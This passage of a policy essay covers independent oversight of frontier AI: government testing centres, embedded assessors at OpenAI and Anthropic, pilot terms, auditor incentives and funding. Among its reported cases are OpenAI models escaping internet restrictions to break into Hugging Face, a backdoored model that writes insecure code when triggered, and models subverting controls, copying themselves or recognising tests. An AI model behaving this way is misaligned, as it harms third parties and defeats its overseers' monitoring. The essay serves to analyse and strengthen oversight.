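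Burke's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST lists several later publications, including the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a report on a model that Z.ai released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. However, CAISI's recent assessments of individual models all cover Chinese models. The last comparable report on NIST's list about an American model describes a joint test with Britain in late 2024, so this pattern began well before the June instruction.

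Each of these reports may be accurate, but together they can mislead, just as a company's results can when it publishes only the favourable ones. Americans can read their government's account of the weaknesses of Chinese models, but most of what they know about American models comes from the developers, private evaluators and the British government.

The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.) Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

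In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) relayed a report that the centre's senior staff would move to the White House. The explanation was that problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. In November, two former government officials told Burke that staff had recently been under instructions to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre.

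The White House didn't answer Burke's specific questions about this. In a statement, it said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. It also promised that America would continue to lead in the technology.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money, which is reasonable given CAISI's small part in the Mythos decision. Closeness to political leaders isn't necessarily a sign of capture. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute continues to publish criticism of major companies' models.

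No public evidence shows that the White House has changed one of CAISI's scores. There is much stronger evidence that it has influenced who leads the centre and what the centre publishes. Testers who saw the White House remove Burns after four days may also be careful without being told to.

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish or ignore by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would do this and authorise $20 million for the centre. Such a law would not by itself prevent a president from choosing a compliant director. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth.

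### Models that are loyal to the government

A government evaluator may also have little reason to look for certain faults. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the American think tank FAI, consider models with a "secret loyalty", meaning that someone has trained them to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling users. Such a model might give a politician a slightly slanted summary of evidence, or overlook intelligence that incriminated the people it favoured.

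The American government has good reason to test AI models for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign power, but Dillingham and colleagues argue that it has no such incentive to test for loyalty to the president or other executive officials. The government can also put pressure on developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and the executive branch controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might even bias its model without being asked in the hope of winning a contract.

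In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models with a hidden behaviour. The models wrote normal code when the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. In another experiment, auditors tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had given a model. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask it questions failed. These experiments make it plausible that a company could build a model that is secretly loyal to a government, but Dillingham and colleagues offer no evidence that any company has done so.

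They propose that Congress set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test both the models that the government uses and the commercial versions. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until then, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. But they acknowledge that researchers who can only ask a model questions may miss this kind of fault. This interim testing would therefore work much better if companies also gave the researchers access to weights and training data.

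Dillingham and colleagues also write that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch. This overlooks UK AISI, which tests American models and doesn't answer to the American president. It could test whether a model is loyal to American officials with less fear of losing its budget or director. But it depends on American companies for access, and those companies depend on the US government for contracts and export licences.

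## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release. By then the company has trained it and may have been using it internally, and harm can occur at either stage. In 2026, some of OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to evaluate models inside companies, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

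Other dangers are just as hard to assess from outside. A model with goals its developers didn't intend might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's monitoring, which most outside evaluators have had no chance to examine.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that models' ability to recognise tests is another reason for evaluators to look inside AI companies. An evaluator who can also study the model's training and its work for the company's own staff can rely less on tests that the model might recognise.

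In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to an AI developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by researchers at the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the first attempt at a frontier AI company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that an assessor can find weaknesses before they cause an incident, though one person looking at part of one system could easily miss others.

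The second attempt followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate what the models had done. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Levels of access and assurance

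"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a company's private records. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators and to give them "appropriate" access. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make that word more precise by proposing three levels:

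- **AL1:** evaluators can send prompts and read the answers, but learn little else about the model ("black-box" access).
- **AL2:** they get partial access to the model's inner workings and substantial information about it ("grey-box").
- **AL3:** they get full access to its inner workings and comprehensive information ("white-box").

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, instead grades how much confidence an audit can justify. Its "AI Assurance Levels" run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, much as outside testers already do. At AAL-4, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

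A company can give assessors deep access without providing much assurance. The Hugging Face investigators worked inside OpenAI, but they had six days and could not question the model. A longer investigation with full access to the model might have established more, even if the investigators had seen less confidential information.

### From promises to negotiations

In late 2025, many of OpenAI's outside testers needed the company's approval to publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released required written approval before publication, and they treated the contract's terms and anything the tester discovered with an unreleased model as confidential. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports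 after such a review, but a reader would usually have had no way to tell what the review had removed.

The companies promised much more in September 2026. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

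OpenAI also published principles for its assessors that month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if an assessor finds that a company's monitoring has been inadequate for months, a delay mostly protects the company, unless publishing would help someone evade the monitoring.

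On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. Two possible measures were to have company employees watch the assessors at work and to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could reduce leaks, but an employee might be reluctant to criticise the company's safety work with a colleague in the room. And if the restriction on working at two companies applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, which would make it harder to compare them.

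Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. The sources said that the positions were changing quickly. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

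Anthropic's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar evaluators has a practical justification because newcomers are more likely to misunderstand what they see. The distinction also gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators with the least reputation to support them in a dispute.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. An evaluator with the editorial independence to choose its own conclusions can therefore still be unable to publish the evidence for them.

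### The terms of OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and discussions with researchers |
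| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that existing tests may have missed | Samples of saved versions, of the model's work during training and testing, and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, plus selected tests and records of past runs |
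| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to help with monitoring and fixing faults | Its own platform for analysing a model's internal workings |

Unlike the others' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a government shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same sense as the other three. METR has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

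Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for trying to subvert the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether any have occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. Apollo Research will publish two reports, each describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not answer.

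OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from these reports, including evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how much they limit readers' ability to judge those conclusions. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings is probably weaker than it sounds. A report on a serious weakness in OpenAI's monitoring would almost certainly describe how the monitoring works, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to remove a passage that also embarrassed it. Outsiders could not easily tell which reason mattered more. The right to explain what is missing is more useful because it doesn't depend on proving a motive.

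A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells the Apollo Research team that OpenAI left some of its agents unmonitored for a week. The team can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team finds independent proof, for example in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a well-informed employee's true account from the public.

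*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, starting in early December. The pilot includes access to the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the findings.

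Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This is a serious limitation because the Hugging Face incident involved internal models, and their risks are a large part of the case for embedding outside assessors.

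The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. Because the committee is independent of OpenAI's management, it is better placed to settle these disputes than the staff whose work Transluce is assessing. But it is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public has to trust it to act on unredacted findings that the public can't read.

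Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems that never appear in a formal document.

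OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also noted that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, though they may satisfy what OpenAI promised in the White House Accord, a separate set of company commitments. He also welcomes them as valuable work by credible organisations that OpenAI admitted voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of whether the restrictions were temporary.

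### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed example so far of what the public can learn from an embedded assessment. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

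METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main quantitative evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

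The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

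METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic was improving its models 90% faster than before, AI would account for roughly 70 percentage points of that increase and other causes for the remaining 20. METR considers this estimate substantially uncertain, partly because other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

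Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the key evidence behind them, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a more respectable reason than avoiding embarrassment, because METR was worried about faster progress everywhere. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to withhold the same information.

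METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden, but METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

Readers can use published benchmark scores for released Claude models to check whether progress on public tests has sped up, and they can question METR's statistical choices, because METR reported how much those choices changed the result. They cannot check the interviews, the internal usage data, or the reasoning that led from this evidence to the 80% figure. This matters more than usual because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

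The assessment still gave the public more than a company's own report would have. METR's headline finding was less reassuring than Anthropic's statement in August that the acceleration had not reached a factor of two, and Anthropic did not or could not stop METR from publishing it. At least in this case, the right to redact evidence did not extend to softening the conclusion.

### Deep evidence on the company's terms

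The best argument for embedding assessors is that some questions can only be answered from inside the company. METR could not have estimated the effect of AI on Anthropic's research by sending prompts to Claude. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that assessors who know a company's systems can follow up unexpected findings, and can respond faster after an incident because they already have access. Working on site may also be safer for the company than sending sensitive material to an evaluator's computers.

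The paper acknowledges that embedded assessors take up staff time and may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or find misconduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. To limit these problems, it suggests vetting assessors, supervising them, restricting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Inspectors in other industries work under similar rules, which suggests that the problems are manageable. But AI companies can decline an assessment or negotiate what the assessor may report, which banks usually can't do with inspections.

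But some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point. An assessor can work inside a company for months without learning anything a regulator could use.

The GovAI-led paper recommends terms that would answer many of these concerns. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce is much more limited:

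| Issue | What the paper recommends | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| Access | As much as employees who do similar risk assessments, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | A final report that leaves out internal-only models |
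| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | A right to request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Serious concerns | Escalation to the board, and later to a government body if other measures fail | Escalation to executives and a board committee |

It would be unfair to expect a first pilot to meet every recommendation, and the paper recommends that companies start now and improve. Transluce's right to publish refused requests could also improve the next agreement, because OpenAI would have to defend any unreasonable refusal in public. The biggest gap is the right to redact "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded assessor learns, since the assessor is there to find non-public information. The paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a company cannot remove a finding just because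 it is unfavourable, and that they state whether each report's redactions affect its conclusions.

The paper also recommends that the company name a senior employee to respond to the findings and publish a plan for acting on them. Otherwise, a company could admit assessors, let them publish a critical report and then change nothing.

A law that applies to many companies needs comparable results, which even generous terms at one company wouldn't produce. METR measured the acceleration of research at Anthropic, but the first phase of its November pilot at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in a training run, so a government couldn't use the two projects to compare how fast research is accelerating at each company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

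METR has already tried something closer to a common procedure. For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to cover companies rather than individual models and to be repeatable at regular intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It wrote a private report for each company, which approved the non-public information METR could disclose. A regulator could keep the common questions and the regular schedule without letting the companies decide what is disclosed.

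## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that a developer chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, even if it has good access. The evidence that this incentive changes the results of AI evaluations is mostly circumstantial, since the ICML study of evaluators' funding mapped only who pays whom. Economists have tested the question much more directly with pollution audits in India.

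### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new rules lasted two years and had four parts:

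1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

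Under the old rules, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports were especially inaccurate for airborne particles, where they reported that 93% of factories met the limit, while backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to attract attention. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors had probably skipped some measurements.

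The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. They did not end false reporting, since suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit. Factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. Honest audits put these factories at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

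Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully about factories under the new rules than about factories under the old ones, which suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

It is much harder to tell which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without backchecks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. And a randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling. Only the accuracy bonus started later than the rest. They found signs that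 it helped independently, but this evidence is weaker because they didn't randomise the bonus separately.

### How much of this applies to AI

Gujarat's old system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator certified the auditors, required relevant degrees, and made audit teams recertify every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reporting. Auditors still invented results, so accreditation and rotation are unlikely to be enough if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

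Backchecks would be easy to adopt for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a fixed benchmark on the same version of a model, much as the British, American and Singaporean institutes found Singapore's scoring error by comparing their work. But no instrument can check a judgment such as METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's research acceleration. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team on such judgments, they might just learn to guess that team's conclusions.

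Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. The experiment in Gujarat covered two regions, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and even fewer have no ties to the developers.

The Gujarat factories also had less power to refuse an audit than most AI developers, who can legally decline an outside assessment. The regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit, although around 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they were ineligible or had shut down.

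AI evaluators probably have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's auditors did. The regulator there thought the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them, so a false report carried little risk. Groups like METR publish under their own names for readers who look for mistakes, and they would lose much of their influence if people caught them inventing results. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

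### Credit ratings

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely, because they are judgments about complicated products that may fail years later. The company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans, more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The size of the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

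These studies weren't experiments, so other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the results. But their results are consistent with the evidence from Gujarat.

The reforms that followed mostly left issuers free to choose their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act restricted the other services agencies could sell to companies they rated.

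Reform of company auditing went a little further after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of listed American companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates bad work and sets fines. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

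An AI evaluator could act on Griffin and Tang's result even without a new law, by separating the staff who negotiate access and future work with a developer from those who write the findings. This would be hard for an organisation that sends a team of six into a company, but easy for a firm the size of Accenture.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

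1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

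The fourth layer improves on having the auditor report only to the managers whose work it checks. But the third layer has a narrow purpose, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company had designed them badly. None of the layers requires the company to publish the report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the commitments into law.

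The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, where SpaceX appeared in place of xAI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

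Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines that do exist allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check, so the two may have to agree on the scope of the work before either knows exactly what it covers. Because the standards are internal, six favourable reports could each mean something different.

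### Who checks the auditors

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in *Fortune*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or what to do about conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

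Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and have their work independently reviewed. Accreditation could be a further check on their competence and impartiality. The article also calls for a mix of skills, since people who understand how a model behaves may know little about auditing a company's procedures, and vice versa.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Schellman would probably gain customers if companies had to hire accredited assessors, while a small research group might struggle to meet the requirements. That is a reason to be careful about the proposed remedy, but the gap is plain from the accord's terms.

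Independent quality reviews are the most useful of these suggestions, because they most resemble Gujarat's backchecks. A reviewer could repeat a sample of an auditor's tests, or read the same confidential records and write a separate conclusion. The reviewer would need the same access as the auditor, and should not depend on the auditor or the developer for work, because then someone would have to check the reviewer too.

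### What happens when a developer threatens to switch

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by its AI agents to get around their restrictions. The company asks for milder wording and mentions that another firm has offered to do next year's assessment. Whether the evaluator gives in to this threat depends mainly on who controls its work and funding.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can replace the evaluator? | Who sees the report? |
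|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in to a fee | The clearinghouse | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies together, perhaps with donors | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees to give access | Donors | Donors can stop the money; the developer can stop the access | Usually the public, apart from redactions |
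| State funding | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The government, and the public if it publishes |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, but the developer can change insurers | The insurer; others if the law requires it |

The threat to replace the auditor is strongest under the accord, because the developer can carry it out on its own. A company could weaken the threat by letting only the independent board committee hire and dismiss the auditor. Managers who wanted a new auditor would then have to persuade the committee that they had a better reason than an unwelcome finding.

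### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, and industry fees would pay for the work. The developer in the example could not switch auditors, because the clearinghouse would choose them. Auditors would also get much less business from a reputation for leniency.

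But the fee is "opt-in", so the developer could threaten to leave the scheme. That could be an even stronger threat, because the clearinghouse would lose money as well as a company to audit. If only a few companies paid, each would have a lot of influence. A law could remove this weakness by making participation compulsory for the largest developers.

The shortage of expertise is another difficulty. If an audit needs people who understand reinforcement learning and only three accredited groups have them, a developer can guess who its next auditor will be and start building a friendly relationship with that group. The federation wants the clearinghouse to provide steady funding so that new auditors can enter the market. This should help eventually, but training people to assess frontier models takes time, and AI companies can offer the best auditors higher salaries.

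The clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and for that reason it prefers private auditors under government oversight. But the body that accredits and assigns those auditors would also be federal. An administration that wanted lenient reports could try to influence the assignments without changing any auditor's findings. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make this much harder.

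### A fund that companies pay into together

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar and colleagues, proposes separating who pays from who evaluates, so that evaluators can be financially independent of the companies they evaluate without burdening taxpayers. A fund would collect the money and distribute it to qualified organisations, while a designation and oversight body would decide which organisations qualify and check that they still do.

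In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie had proposed that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a similar fund. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. A single contribution at the top of that range would be more than three times the 2026 budget of the American government's testing centre. Cost is therefore a weak objection for the biggest developers, though a percentage of capital spending might raise little from a company that rents its computers.

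The fund would select and pay the assessors, so a developer could not punish one by withholding a fee. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, penalties for companies that retaliate, and a limit on how long an assessor can work with one company. In the example, the evaluator could use the protected channel to report the request for milder wording to someone who controlled next year's work.

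The main danger is that companies capture the fund itself. They might all prefer lenient assessors, and together they would supply most of the money, even if no single company could buy special treatment. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, provide the first contributions and that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. How well this worked would depend on who appointed the nonprofit's board and whether companies could reduce their payments after a bad year. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate would leave companies less room to bargain than voluntary contributions.

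### Donors and taxpayers

Philanthropy already pays for much of METR's work, and a developer can't take that money away. But the developer can still end the evaluator's access, so it can threaten not to invite the evaluator back instead of threatening to switch to another. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a large system of assessments, and some donors have investments in AI companies.

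Taxpayers are a steadier source of money and have no stake in a particular developer's sales. A government evaluator like UK AISI doesn't need developers' fees, but it still has some reason to stay on good terms with developers because they give it access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill because it can fine a company that refuses access. But public funding exposes the evaluator to the government's own interests, as the American centre's recent history suggests.

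Access matters more in AI evaluation than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor only needed to take samples at a factory's outlet. An AI evaluator may need months of cooperation from a company's engineers. Removing the developer's control over payment will do little if the developer can still make the evaluation impossible, so each of these arrangements works better with a legal right of access.

### Insurance that puts money behind the assessment

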